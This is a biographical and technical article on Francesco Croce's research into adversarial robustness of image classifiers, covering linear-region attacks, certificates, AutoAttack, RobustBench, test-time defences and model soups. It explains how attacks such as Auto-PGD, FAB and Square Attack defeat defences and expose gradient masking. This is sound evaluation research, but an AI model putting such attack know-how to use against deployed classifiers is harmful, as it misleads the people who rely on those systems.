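# Francesco Croce: career and research from Tübingen to EPFL and Aalto

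## From mathematics in Turin to a doctorate on adversarial examples, 2010 to 2019

Francesco Croce is a machine learning researcher who studies robustness, meaning whether an image classifier, or more recently a model that handles both images and text, still answers correctly when someone has deliberately altered its input. He studied mathematics at the University of Turin and then took a doctorate in computer science at the University of Tübingen, where he worked on AutoAttack, a test of image classifiers' robustness, and RobustBench, a benchmark for it. He interned at DeepMind in London during his doctorate and afterwards held a postdoctoral position at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. According to his homepage, he has been an assistant professor at Aalto University since October 2025. He is also a principal investigator at the ELLIS Institute Finland.

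Croce came to adversarial examples from probability theory. His CV lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics for finance and insurance (2010 to 2013), with a thesis on tic-tac-toe on hypercubes, and a master's degree in mathematics (2014 to 2016), with a thesis on estimation techniques for generalized Poisson processes, which model events that happen at random times. He finished both with 110 out of 110 cum laude. Adversarial examples first appear as his subject on an old staff page at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, where he introduced himself as a doctoral student interested in "both theoretical and applied research".

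That staff page complicates the dates of the doctorate. Croce's CV dates it from September 2017 to September 2023 and names only Tübingen, while in the Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus* he recalls being a student there between 2018 and 2023. The dates probably differ because his supervisor moved. Matthias Hein, who works on reliable and comprehensible machine learning, had taught at Saarland since 2011. On 6 June 2018, the University of Tübingen's press release *Cyber Valley* (2018) announced his appointment to a chair that Bosch had endowed with 5.5 million euros. Croce seems to have started in Saarbrücken in 2017 and followed Hein a year later. Croce and Hein's first joint paper, *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018), dates from the middle of the move and lists Croce still at Saarland and Hein already at Tübingen.

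### Measuring robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Before testing a model against such inputs, a researcher has to choose a threat model, which is the set of changes an attacker may make. This set usually contains every change up to a certain size, measured by an lp-norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, the l2-norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the l1-norm is the sum of the changes to all pixel values, ignoring their signs.

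A toy classifier labels an image of four pixels with brightness 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It adds the first two values, subtracts the last two, and answers "cat" if the result is above zero and "dog" otherwise. Here the score is 0.1, so the answer is "cat". If an attacker darkens the first two pixels by 0.03 and brightens the last two by 0.03, the score drops by 0.12 to −0.02 and the answer changes to "dog". The change measures 0.03 in l-infinity, 0.06 in l2 and 0.12 in l1. Under a threat model that allows changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, about 0.031, this attack succeeds. Under one that allows only 0.02, the score can fall by at most 0.08, so the answer stays "cat". This calculation is a certificate, a proof that no allowed change can alter the answer.

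Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. It can rarely be computed exactly for a deep network, because finding the smallest harmful change is NP-hard and exact methods become too slow as networks grow. But attacks give an upper bound and certificates give a lower one. Suppose an attack fools a model on 40 of 100 test images, and a certificate proves that no allowed change can fool it on 35 of the others. Robust accuracy is then between 35% and 60%. The model might be robust on the remaining 25 images, or the attack might have been too weak. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is, and a weak proof method makes it look less robust.

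The main practical defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. The version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues generates them with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the model's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed set. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) states that only adversarial training and methods with provable guarantees had so far withstood later attacks. Croce worked on both stronger attacks and networks whose robustness is easier to prove.

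### An attack built on linear regions

Both lines of work rely on the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of possible images into a huge number of flat-sided regions and is linear (strictly speaking, affine) inside each one. A ReLU is a unit that passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Within a region, no unit switches between these two states, so the network computes a weighted sum plus a constant for each class, much like the toy classifier.

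Within one region, the smallest change that flips the decision is easy to find. For the l2-norm, it is the solution of a convex quadratic program, which standard software handles well. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the network's depth, so Croce and Hein sampled them. Their algorithm starts from an adversarial example found by DeepFool, a fast existing attack. It picks random points around that example and a few other good candidates, solves the quadratic program in each point's region, keeps the smallest change so far and then searches nearby. With their settings, it visits at most 1,531 regions per image.

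The attack is "gradient-free" in that it does not follow the gradient of the model's error, but it is still a white-box attack because it uses the model's internals. Croce and Hein expected it to be harder to block with gradient masking, which makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist.

On two very small networks for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they could compare the attack with an exact solver, and the attack found the true minimum for all 50 test images. The attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, then the state of the art, sometimes made a change 45% larger than necessary. The new attack also beat Carlini-Wagner on average on 16 of 18 larger networks, trained on MNIST, German traffic signs and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, by 1.3% to 9%. These gains were modest, and the networks were fully connected, with no more than 10,240 hidden units.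 The paper won an honourable mention at the German Conference on Pattern Recognition.

Memory was the obstacle to scaling up, because describing a region takes one inequality per unit, each as long as the image. Croce and Hein worked with Jonas Rauber, also at Tübingen and joint first author, to write a solver that never stores these inequalities. It needs only their products with vectors, which forward and backward passes through the network supply, so the computation fits on a graphics card. It also stops searching a region once a bound rules out any improvement there. The new version ran more than a thousand times faster and could handle convolutional and residual networks, the largest with 2.88 million units.

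The most striking result concerned an MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained against l-infinity changes. Against l2 changes of up to 2.0, the network's robust accuracy was 64.4% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 53.6% under PGD with 10,000 random restarts, but only 3.2% under the attack by Croce and colleagues. This showed that standard attacks could make a nearly defenceless model look fairly robust, though it did not refute the network's defence, which was trained for a different norm. Across 45 combinations of dataset, model and radius, each rival attack overestimated robust accuracy by at least 50 percentage points in at least one case, while the new attack was never more than 5 points above the best result.

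The advantage was uneven, though. On CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner did slightly better on average, and on the largest networks PGD was about as good. The new attack also took 150 hours for 500 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 55 for Carlini-Wagner, and its fast solver worked only for the l2-norm. It was very good at exposing false confidence in defences, but these limits made it unlikely that everyone proposing a defence would run it.

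### From regions to proofs

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) used the same geometry to obtain certificates in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*. Saarland University's *People* page lists Maksym Andriushchenko, who later became a regular co-author, as a research assistant in Hein's old group.

In the toy example, the distance to the point where the answer flips is the score divided by the combined size of the weights: 0.1/4, or 0.025 in l-infinity. The same formula works for a ReLU network, but only as long as the image stays inside its region. So two distances matter for an image $x$: the distance $d_D(x)$ to the decision boundary, computed as if the network were linear everywhere, and the distance $d_B(x)$ to the edge of the region. If the decision boundary is nearer, $d_D(x)$ is exactly the smallest change that flips the answer. If the edge is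 nearer, the network might do anything beyond it, but up to the edge the answer cannot change. Either way, no change smaller than

$$\min\{d_B(x),\, d_D(x)\}$$

can fool the network.

In an ordinary network the regions are so small that this guarantee is worth almost nothing. The remedy was to enlarge them during training. The Maximum Margin Regularizer, or MMR, adds a penalty to the training objective:

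$$h\big(d_B(x)/\gamma_B\big)+h\big(d_D(x)/\gamma_D\big),\qquad\text{where } h(t)=\max(0,\,1-t)$$

The penalty vanishes once both boundaries lie farther from the training image than the target distances $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$. For misclassified images, $d_D$ counts as negative, so they always incur a penalty. In practice, the authors pushed away several of the nearest boundaries at once. Without the region term, the average l2 change that a proof could rule out on a ten-layer traffic-sign network fell from 0.64 to 0.12.

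Large regions also help other proof methods. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake's *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes an exact checker whose running time depends largely on how many ReLUs might switch state under the allowed changes. Croce and colleagues ran it on 1,000 MNIST images, with a limit of two minutes per image. On an ordinary network, it took almost 2,000 minutes in total and reached an answer for 1% of the images. On MMR networks, it took 35 to 79 minutes and reached an answer for at least 99.3%.

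The provable-robustness papers report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, so here the attack gives the lower bound and the proof gives the upper one. For a convolutional network on MNIST with l-infinity changes of up to 0.1, MMR combined with adversarial training gave 3.6% for both bounds, so that was the exact robust error on the images tested. Adversarial training alone gave a lower bound of 3.0% and an upper bound of 100%. That network may well have been just as robust, but there was no way to prove it. CIFAR-10 was harder. With changes of up to 2/255, robust error was between 47.9% and 54.2%, and error on unaltered images rose from 24.6% to 35.4%. A rival method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had a better upper bound there, 48.0%, but slightly higher error on unaltered images.

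The certificates also gave a way to check attacks. On one fully connected traffic-sign network, the theorem gave the exact smallest adversarial change for 12,596 of 12,630 test images. For 2,330 of those images, the Carlini-Wagner attack found a change at least 10% larger than this minimum. For convolutional networks, the theorem almost never gave the exact answer.

All these certificates covered one norm at a time, but an attacker can use a perturbation that is small in a different norm. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, looked for a guarantee that would hold for every norm from l1 to l-infinity by certifying only those two. If a linear classifier gives the same answer throughout an l1-ball and an l-infinity ball around an image, both balls lie on the same side of its decision boundary, and so does their convex hull,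 which includes the points between them. For the norms in between, the hull guarantees larger radii than the two balls alone. On MNIST, with radii of 1 in l1 and 0.1 in l-infinity, it raises the guaranteed l2 radius from about 0.105 to 0.316. The radius from the hull also does not shrink as images get larger.

The resulting method, MMR-Universal, enlarges the regions in the l1 and l-infinity norms at once. The table gives its results when an attacker may use l1, l2 or l-infinity changes, with robust error measured on the first 1,000 test images.

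| Dataset | Largest l1, l2 and l-infinity change | Error on unaltered images | Robust error: lower bound (attacks) | Robust error: upper bound (proof) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1; 0.3; 0.1 | 3.0% | 12.4% | 20.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1; 0.3; 0.1 | 18.6% | 43.5% | 52.9% |
| German traffic signs | 3; 0.2; 4/255 | 16.0% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2; 0.1; 2/255 | 47.0% | 63.8% | 64.6% |

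Most other methods had upper bounds at or near 100%, so these were the first meaningful guarantees of their kind on all four datasets. But on CIFAR-10 the method doubled the error on unaltered images, from 23.3% for an ordinary network to 47.0%. Adversarial training against all three norms also had a lower robust error under attack, 4.9% on MNIST and 57.1% on CIFAR-10, though it gave no provable guarantee.

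Proofs of robustness worked for small networks and small changes to the input, so anyone with a larger model had to rely on attacks to test it. *On evaluating adversarial robustness*, a guide to testing defences, attributes much of the field's trouble to the difficulty of security evaluations. Croce's own comparisons had shown that the choice of attack could change the result by more than 50 percentage points in the worst case. Researchers who proposed a new defence usually chose the attacks themselves, and they had an incentive to stop once their model had survived. Readers had little reason to trust the reported robust accuracy until someone else had attacked the model.

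## AutoAttack and RobustBench, 2020 to 2021

Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that anyone could run on a new defence without choosing any settings, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020. In their paper, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, they argued that existing attacks needed fresh tuning for every defence, so even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. Later that year, they and six colleagues built RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack.

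### How PGD misjudged defences

PGD, the usual test, moves the image a fixed distance at each iteration, and the right distance differs from network to network. If the distance is poorly chosen, the loss levels off early and further iterations barely help. A paper could therefore report a high iteration count and still have used a weak attack.

PGD's usual objective, the cross-entropy loss, caused a separate problem. A classifier gives each class $i$ a raw score $z_i$, its logit. Cross-entropy converts the logits into probabilities $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ and takes $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the image $x$ is

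$$(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Suppose there are three classes with logits 10, 8 and 2, and the first class is correct. The probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.03%, and PGD has a gradient to follow. If the developer multiplies every logit by 100, the classifier's prediction for each image stays the same. But the second class now has a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The probability of the correct class rounds to one and every term in the gradient vanishes, so PGD doesn't move.

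This is one kind of gradient masking. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) lists others, such as operations with no useful derivative and random components that make the gradient noisy, and notes that many defences masked their gradients unintentionally.

A CIFAR-10 network by Tianyu Pang and colleagues showed both of PGD's problems. They had reported a robust accuracy of 31.4% against l-infinity changes of up to 8/255, using PGD with their own loss because cross-entropy worked badly on the network. Croce and Hein returned to cross-entropy in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, first posted in 2019 and published in 2020. PGD then left 90.2% robust accuracy. This fell to 12.9% when they divided the logits by a million, which doesn't change the network's predictions, and to 2.5% when they also made the step five times as long. The longer step had made no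 difference before the rescaling, so tuning the step size alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Auto-PGD and a loss that ignores scale

Auto-PGD, the new version of PGD, chooses its own step size. The user sets only the number of iterations. It starts with a step of twice the allowed radius $\epsilon$, enough to carry a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Each iteration first computes an ordinary PGD step and then mixes it with the previous move:

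$$z^{(k+1)}=P\big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\nabla f(x^{(k)})\big)$$

$$x^{(k+1)}=P\big(x^{(k)}+0.75\,(z^{(k+1)}-x^{(k)})+0.25\,(x^{(k)}-x^{(k-1)})\big)$$

Here $z^{(k+1)}$ is an image, not a logit, $f$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the step size, and $P$ pulls the image back into the allowed set. For l-infinity attacks, the sign of the gradient replaces the gradient. The last term is momentum, which keeps the large early steps from changing direction too abruptly.

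At certain checkpoints the algorithm tests whether the step is still a good size. With 100 iterations, these fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The gaps shrink by three iterations at a time until they reach six, which leaves a long period for exploring with large steps and then allows more frequent adjustments. The algorithm halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss. At the first checkpoint, this means fewer than 17 of 22.
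- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then. This catches a search that is going round in circles.

After halving the step, Auto-PGD returns to the image with the highest loss so far and searches more finely around it.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defences against l-infinity changes. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 defences. The average gain was small, though. Auto-PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the version of PGD that won most often.

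Changing the loss made a bigger difference. Croce and Hein's Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR, is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{z_{\text{rival}}-z_y}{z_{\text{1st}}-z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

where $z_{\text{rival}}$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and $z_{\text{1st}}$ and $z_{\text{3rd}}$ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. The numerator is negative as long as the correct class leads, so the loss becomes positive once the attack succeeds. For logits 10, 8 and 2, it is $(8-10)/(10-2)=-0.25$. Multiplied by 100, the logits are 1,000, 800 and 200, and the loss is $-200/800$, again −0.25. An older loss by Carlini and Wagner uses only the numerator, so it would go from −2 to −200. With DLR instead of cross-entropy, Auto-PGD's average across the 43 defences fell from 54.00% to 48.53%.

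### FAB and Square Attack

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, looks for the smallest change to an image that flips the network's answer. Like Croce's earlier attack on linear regions, it relies on a network being close to linear around any one image. At each iteration it approximates the nearest decision boundary by a flat surface, projects both the current point and the original image onto it, and moves to a weighted average of the two projections, going slightly past the surface. Including the original image keeps the change small. Once the answer flips, FAB goes a tenth of the way back towards the original and searches again. It has no step size to tune, and rescaling the logits doesn't affect it. Without any adjustment, it reduced the robust accuracy of Pang's network to 0.3%. In Croce and Hein's tests on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, FAB reduced average robust accuracy against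 l2 changes to 35.6%, compared with 44.9% for PGD, both with 100 restarts. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, PGD was slightly better for l2 and l-infinity.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced a black-box attack that uses no gradients, only the model's score for each class. Its l-infinity version starts by covering the image with random vertical stripes at the maximum allowed change. It then repeatedly recolours a randomly placed square, again at the maximum, and keeps the result only if the correct class's lead shrinks. The squares cover about 5% of the image at first and get smaller over time. They suit convolutional networks, whose filters process small square patches. On one ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares and 339 with the same number of scattered pixels. Because the attack doesn't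 use gradients, gradient masking cannot block it. The MNIST network by Madry and colleagues had seemed fairly robust to l2 changes of up to 2.0, but its accuracy was 59.8% under PGD with 100 restarts and 16.7% under Square Attack. The linear-region attack had lowered it further.

### Four attacks, counted at their worst

AutoAttack combines four attacks: Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, a targeted form of FAB, and Square Attack. The targeted attacks run once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. The gradient-based attacks get 100 iterations per run, and Square Attack gets 5,000 queries.

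An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Robust accuracy under this worst-case evaluation is therefore at most the accuracy under the strongest single attack, and it is lower whenever another attack succeeds on an image the strongest one missed. For example, if one attack fools images 1 to 60 out of 100 and another fools images 41 to 100, robust accuracy is 40% under each attack alone but 0% under both combined.

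The attacks also fail on different kinds of network. The table shows two CIFAR-10 defences from Croce and Hein's study, with l-infinity changes of up to 8/255 for Pang's network and 0.031 for the one by Chang Xiao and colleagues. All figures after the first row are robust accuracies.

| Test | Pang et al. (2020) | Xiao et al. (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 93.52% | 79.28% |
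| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 89.48% | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 0.00% | 32.34% |
| FAB, targeted | 0.00% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 20.44% |
| AutoAttack, all four | 0.00% | 18.50% |
| Reported by the defence's developers | 31.4% | 52.4% |

With cross-entropy alone, Pang's network would have looked like the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the study, but it had no robustness. On Xiao's network, FAB failed on every image. That network keeps only the strongest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero, so its output can change abruptly as the image changes, which makes the gradient unreliable for finding adversarial examples. Square Attack did best there, though other attacks found adversarial examples that it missed.

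The study covered 49 deterministic models, which always give the same answer to the same image. For 48 of them, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the developers had published. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than the developers had obtained with 180 restarts of PGD. Several defences that their developers had claimed were better than the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues turned out to be much weaker.

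On one MNIST model, AutoAttack was nearly as strong as any attack could be. The model's developers had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. Most models had no such proof, so AutoAttack's figure gave only an upper bound on their robust accuracy. Croce and Hein wanted AutoAttack to become "the minimal test for any new defense" and did not present it as the ultimate attack.

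### A leaderboard with entry rules

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used AutoAttack to set up a permanent comparison of models. They ran the attack themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures. When they published the paper in 2021, RobustBench had more than 120 evaluations and offered more than 80 of the models for download. Its leaderboards covered CIFAR-10, its 100-class version CIFAR-100, and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could make l-infinity changes of up to 8/255 or l2 changes of up to 0.5. Other leaderboards measured accuracy on images with common corruptions rather than attacks. Croce and others later used the same format for language models in JailbreakBench.

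In the abstract of a talk, Croce promised accurate evaluation for "a large class of adversarial defenses", which is less than all of them. RobustBench excludes three kinds of model:

- **Models whose gradients are generally zero**, for instance because they round the input to a few levels. Gradient-based attacks cannot work on them, and black-box attacks are usually weaker.
- **Models with random components.** Their answers can change from one run to the next, so robust accuracy needs a different definition, and the noise makes standard attacks less effective.
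- **Models that optimise something at test time**, a group that Croce studied in 2022. Computing gradients through the optimisation is difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues accepted that these rules could bias the leaderboard. They preferred reliable results for fewer defences, and said they would relax the rules if a dependable standard test appeared. This seems reasonable for a ranking, but it means that a defence isn't necessarily weak because RobustBench doesn't list it.

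AutoAttack could still overestimate the robustness of some models that met the rules. On Xiao's network, Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 points after the white-box attacks had finished, which is suspicious because an attacker with access to the gradients should normally do better. Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points. They also asked other researchers to submit adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, and added a column for the lowest robust accuracy from any attack.

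Collecting so many models in one place also allowed researchers to study the side effects of robust training. Most of the networks trained against l-infinity changes were underconfident, meaning their confidence was well below their accuracy. The average calibration error, which measures this mismatch, was 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network.

### Overfitting to AutoAttack

Developers can end up with defences that pass a shared test without being robust. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues found that AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of several models whose accuracy under adaptive attacks was almost zero. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a small convolutional network that, placed in front of a classifier, makes gradient-based attacks fail even though every operation remains differentiable. Black-box attacks such as Square Attack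 can still work on the resulting model, but randomly combining several such models defeats those attacks too. RobustBench's ban on randomness excludes the random combination but not the single model. To identify the single model, the benchmark depends on its warning and on people willing to write adaptive attacks.

In 2021 the best CIFAR-10 model against l-infinity changes, by Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues, had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. In April 2026 it ranked eleventh on RobustBench, and a network by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, led with 73.71%. MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, would have led with its 75.28% under AutoAttack, but it ranked second because an adaptive attack had reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

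MeanSparse's developers had added it to Bartoldson's network, and under the adaptive attack their version scored slightly below the original. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the original network scored 42.66%, while the version with MeanSparse scored 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adaptive attack. The apparent improvement disappeared on both leaderboards, and neither entry carried the warning. The criticism of fixed tests is therefore right about AutoAttack used on its own. The ranking held up because someone had run a further attack, and using AutoAttack doesn't ensure that anyone will do so for the next defence.

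### What the ranking leaves out

In *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 study, Niklas Bunzel objected that robustness papers rarely show how much a defence reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 RobustBench models with models trained without any defence. On unaltered images, the 98 models on the CIFAR-10 l-infinity leaderboard were on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended model, which reached 99.5%, and 7.6 points less accurate than undefended models of the same or a similar architecture. The second comparison better isolates the effect of robust training, but for about half of all the models Bunzel had to use a related architecture because no figure for the exact one was available.

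RobustBench does include one baseline, an ordinary network in last place on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and a robust accuracy of zero. The leader's 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images is about one point below that network's but almost six points below Bunzel's 99.5%. A single old baseline is too little for a reader deciding whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy. Bunzel also relied on AutoAttack's figures alone and so named MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model, which the adaptive result contradicts.

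A more basic limitation is that small lp-norm changes are only one kind of attack. Croce and colleagues wrote that robustness to them is necessary but not sufficient, and that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. *Auto-ART* (2026) also tests ten models from the CIFAR-10 l-infinity leaderboard against l1 and l2 changes, and argues that this reveals failures that testing with a single norm misses. That fits Croce's earlier work on guarantees for several norms at once. But some of *Auto-ART*'s tests are very harsh. Its largest l-infinity change, 0.3, is almost ten times the leaderboard's limit of 8/255, so failing at that size is weak evidence against a model trained for the smaller limit.

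Researchers still used both tools in 2026, although the newest model that Bunzel found on RobustBench dated from 2024. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a paper on a new defence, reported results under AutoAttack and said it was widely regarded as the most reliable evaluation. In November, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) used nine CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models from RobustBench to test an attack that changes only a few pixels. RobustBench has no leaderboard for this threat model.

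## Test-time defences, DeepMind and the thesis, 2022 to 2024

RobustBench excludes models that run an optimisation every time they classify an image, so its leaderboards cannot show whether such defences work. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine of these defences one at a time and found that none clearly improved on ordinary robust networks. The paper lists Croce and Hein at Tübingen. Their co-authors Sven Gowal, Evan Shelhamer and Taylan Cemgil worked at DeepMind, and Thomas Brunner at Everyday Robots. The paper appeared in February 2022, four months before Croce's internship at DeepMind.

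### Defences that adapt to each image

A test-time defence either "purifies" the image, changing it to undo a possible attack before the classifier processes it, or adjusts the network itself. One of the nine defences uses a detector that estimates whether someone has tampered with an image. It changes each image in ten small steps to lower that estimate, then classifies the result.

AutoAttack isn't designed for test-time defences, because their extra steps interfere with its gradients. Developers therefore often attacked the underlying network alone and fed the resulting images to the full defence. This gave the detector-based defence a robust accuracy of 56.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.3% for the underlying network, so the defence seemed to help. When Croce and colleagues attacked the whole defence, its robust accuracy fell to 43.8%.

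AutoAttack's default settings made such transfers even less reliable. When AutoAttack fails to fool a network, it returns the original image, so most images transferred from a fairly robust network are unaltered. On a defence that adds a layer based on a differential equation, AutoAttack's images gave a robust accuracy of 60.9%. Images from Auto-PGD gave 52.2%, because Croce and colleagues kept the most damaging change the attack had found even when the underlying network still classified the image correctly.

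They attacked the full defences mostly by combining Auto-PGD with two older techniques. One substitutes a simple approximation for a step that blocks the gradient, and the other averages gradients over several runs to cancel the randomness that some defences add. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against l-infinity changes of up to 8/255.

| What the defence does | Running time compared with the underlying network | Reported | Croce and colleagues | Underlying network alone |
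|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a differential-equation layer | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Raises confidence in the first answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Purifies the image with a detector | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Pushes the image away from every class | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Fits the image to a self-supervised network | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Repairs the image in a single step | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
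| Corrects the network's activations | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Makes two augmented copies of the image agree | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

The defence that corrects activations was tested against changes of only 2/255. Croce and colleagues obtained the 34.5% figure by rerunning a test in which its developers had obtained 50%.

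Five of the defences used a network that was already robust, and none made it more robust. Four had lower robust accuracy than the network alone, though three of the differences were two percentage points or less on 1,000 images. The other four defences added some robustness to networks that had little or none, but the best of them reached only 33.7% robust accuracy and took 176 times as long to run.

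The defence that raises a classifier's confidence in its first answer cannot change that answer, but it can flatten the gradient, much as multiplying the logits does. A large gain from this defence can therefore be illusory. Against RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, the network had the same robust accuracy with and without the defence.

Two of the tests were inexact. Croce and colleagues had to write their own version of one defence because its developers had released no code, and they ran the 407× defence on batches of 50 images instead of 512, which may have weakened it. They still considered the approach promising, especially if it could increase an attacker's computation even more than the defender's. But the most effective attack differed from one defence to the next, so they offered recommendations instead of a standard test. This supports RobustBench's decision to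 leave such models out.

### Turning one kind of robustness into several

Croce presented a second paper at ICML 2022, *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021). A network trained against l-infinity changes usually remains vulnerable to l1 changes, and training against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together can take up to three times as much computation as training against one. Croce and Hein showed that a short extra round of training could add the missing robustness to an existing network.

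Croce and Hein relied on the convex hull from their earlier work on guarantees for several norms. With the usual CIFAR-10 limits of 8/255 in l-infinity and 12 in l1, the two balls alone cover l2 changes of up to about 0.22. Their convex hull covers changes of up to 0.62, which is more than the usual l2 limit of 0.5. A linear classifier that withstands the l1 and l-infinity attacks therefore needs no l2 training. They conjectured that this would be roughly true of deep networks, and their experiments supported it.

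Their method, extreme norms adversarial training or E-AT, uses only one of the two attacks on each batch of images. It picks norm $p$ with probability

$$\frac{r_p}{r_1+r_\infty}$$

where $r_p$ is the share of training images on which attacks in that norm have recently succeeded. If l1 attacks succeed on 60% of images and l-infinity attacks on 30%, two-thirds of the batches get an l1 attack.

For a small network trained on CIFAR-10, one pass through the data took 160 seconds with E-AT and 466 seconds with a method that runs all three attacks and trains on the most damaging one. After three passes, both methods gave a robust accuracy of 42.2% when the attacker could choose any of the three norms. The simplest method, picking one of the three norms at random, was as fast as E-AT and gave 41.0%, only 1.2 percentage points lower.

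The speed mattered more for large networks. Croce and Hein took a very large CIFAR-10 network that Gowal and colleagues had trained against l-infinity changes and fine-tuned it for three passes. Its l1 robust accuracy rose from 8.1% to 58.3%, and its accuracy against all three norms rose from 8.1% to 51.2%, the best result reported at the time. Its l-infinity robust accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, a single pass raised a vision transformer's accuracy against all three norms from 2.7% to 26.7% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 72.8% to 68.0%.

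Fine-tuning a non-robust network in this way did not give competitive results. The method therefore takes little compute only if a robust network is already available, and RobustBench had made many of those available for download.

### Model soups at DeepMind

Croce interned at DeepMind from June to November 2022, hosted by Gowal. His main project built on quick fine-tuning, which can turn one robust network into several specialised versions. Averaging the parameters of these versions might give any desired mixture of their strengths without more training. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, which they presented at the computer vision conference CVPR.

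A "model soup", a term from Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues, is a single network with the parameters

$$\theta^{w}=\sum_i w_i\,\theta^i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

where $\theta^i$ are the parameters of the individual networks. Suppose a parameter is 0.2 in one network and 0.6 in another. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, it becomes 0.3 in the soup. Weights can also be negative: 1.25 and −0.25 give 0.1, which lies beyond the first network. The parameters have to correspond for this to work, so Croce and colleagues fine-tuned all the versions from the same robust network.

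Shifting the weights from an l-infinity network to an l1 network gradually exchanged one kind of robustness for the other. Some soups were more robust in a given norm than the network specialised for it. But the best CIFAR-10 soup reached only 42.0% robust accuracy against all three norms together, compared with 47.2% for a network trained on all three attacks. With soups, however, a developer could change the balance without retraining.

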